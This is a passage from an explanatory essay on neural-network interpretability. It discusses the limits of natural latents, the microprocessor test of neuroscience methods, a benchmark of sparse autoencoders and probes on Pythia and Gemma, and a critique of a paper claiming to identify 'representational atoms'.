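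Small differences between Alice's and Bob's predictions are more of a problem. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* points out that the guarantee can fail if their predictions match only approximately. It may fail even if Bob just allows a tiny chance that a quite different process produced the observations. No two people make exactly the same predictions, and neither do a person and a network, so this is probably the biggest gap between the theorem and practice.

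The online version of *Natural Latents* at first announced a proof that if there is a natural latent of a looser kind, whose exact value the observations need not reveal, there is also one of the stricter kind. An update says the proof has a fatal flaw and the problem is still open.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Theorems show what perfect data could establish, but researchers can test how well a method works in practice by trying it on something they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They could record every transistor perfectly, and engineers know exactly how the chip works. They used three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as the chip's "behaviours".

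Researchers removed each transistor in turn from a chip that runs video games and checked which games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they carry out tiny steps, such as part of an addition, that only that game happened to need. Calling one of them a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would therefore be misleading. The activity of other transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although they had no special role in producing brightness. An analysis of activity across the whole chip picked out some real parts of the design, such as the clock signal, but none of the methods revealed how the chip is organised.

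Removing the *Donkey Kong* transistor stops the game, so it would pass a test of whether the chip uses it, but the label would still be wrong. Testing many more programs would have exposed the mistake, just as testing a cell on more pictures can show that it doesn't respond only to one celebrity. A chip is in some ways a harsh test, because brains often produce similar activity for similar things, and the chip's designers had no reason to make it do so.

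### Four known concepts in a language model

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of methods for reading language models. They generated more than 380,000 sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment and subject area. They fed the sentences to two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and checked how well linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder recovered the properties.

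All four properties could be recovered almost perfectly from the autoencoders' features, and most features responded to only one property. But the autoencoders tended to split each property across several features, and recovering a property as well as possible generally took about ten. A single feature for "past tense" would therefore capture only part of what the activity carried about it. Probes matched the known labels better than single autoencoder features did, unless two properties nearly always occurred together in the training sentences.

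The researchers then steered the models with the feature that best matched each value, such as "positive sentiment", and used probes on the last layer to measure the effect on every property. The intended value became stronger, but so did many unrelated ones. The researchers divided the intended effect by the total effect on the values of other properties, and the average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. At 0.25, the side effects added up to four times the intended effect, but they were spread over seven to nine other values, so each averaged about half the intended effect.

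Each feature seems to affect several properties by itself, which would explain the unwanted side effects of steering. The evidence is against interference between features as the cause. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so the side effects are predictable. The test used strong pushes, at five times a feature's highest normal value, and gentler ones might be more selective.

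The known answers in these tests are facts about the sentences. Nobody knows whether the models use voice or tense as separate concepts, and the past-tense experiment showed that a network can carry such information without using it. A stricter test would use a network whose algorithm the researchers wrote themselves, because they would then know what the network represents as well as what its input contains.

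### The claim to have found representational atoms

In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) claimed to have defined the basic units of a network's representations and found a way to identify them. They call a set of directions "atoms" if every activity vector is a sum of at most K of them and any two overlap by less than 1/(2K − 1). This limit ensures that there is only one way to write each vector as such a sum. If K is 50, the limit is about 0.01.

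Their method is a sparse autoencoder that ignores weak activity, positive or negative. They compared it with four other kinds on eight combinations of model and data, including image generators, and it did best on both measures every time. It reproduced 85 to 97 percent of the variation in the activity and scored above 98 percent on what they call stability. Dictionaries with higher stability also tended to have features with more consistent meanings.

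"Stability" here means that the atoms in one dictionary overlap very little. A high score does not show that a second training run would find the same atoms. Nor does it show that every pair of atoms is under the overlap limit, which the proof of uniqueness requires. A dictionary of 10,000 atoms has about 50 million pairs, so a score of 98 percent could leave about a million pairs over the limit.

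The formula for overlap causes another problem, because its values shrink as the dictionary grows. For ten evenly spaced directions in a plane, the cosine between neighbours is 0.95, but the formula gives an overlap of 0.19, below the limit of 0.33 for sums of two atoms. Yet any vector in the plane can be written as a weighted sum of any two of the ten, so the answer is far from unique. The proof works only if each direction has length 1 on the same scale as the overlaps, and with more atoms than neurons they can't all have that length. Rescaling the directions would repair the proof but make the condition harder to meet.

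The identification theorem of Hu and colleagues proves only that a suitable autoencoder exists. They set the autoencoder's weights to the true atoms and prove that it then reproduces the activity exactly. They do not prove that training will find this autoencoder, or that no other dictionary would do as well. Their results are good evidence for a better sparse autoencoder, but not for a unique set of basic units.

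They also compared the atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts describe words by simple components of meaning. Only about 1 percent of these components matched a single atom, and most needed more than six atoms. This agrees with Mueller and colleagues' finding that autoencoders split up familiar concepts. The combinations matched much better than single atoms, but the researchers had searched all layers for the combinations that matched best, and a search that wide will find some good matches by luck. Repeating the search with the HowNet labels shuffled would show how many.
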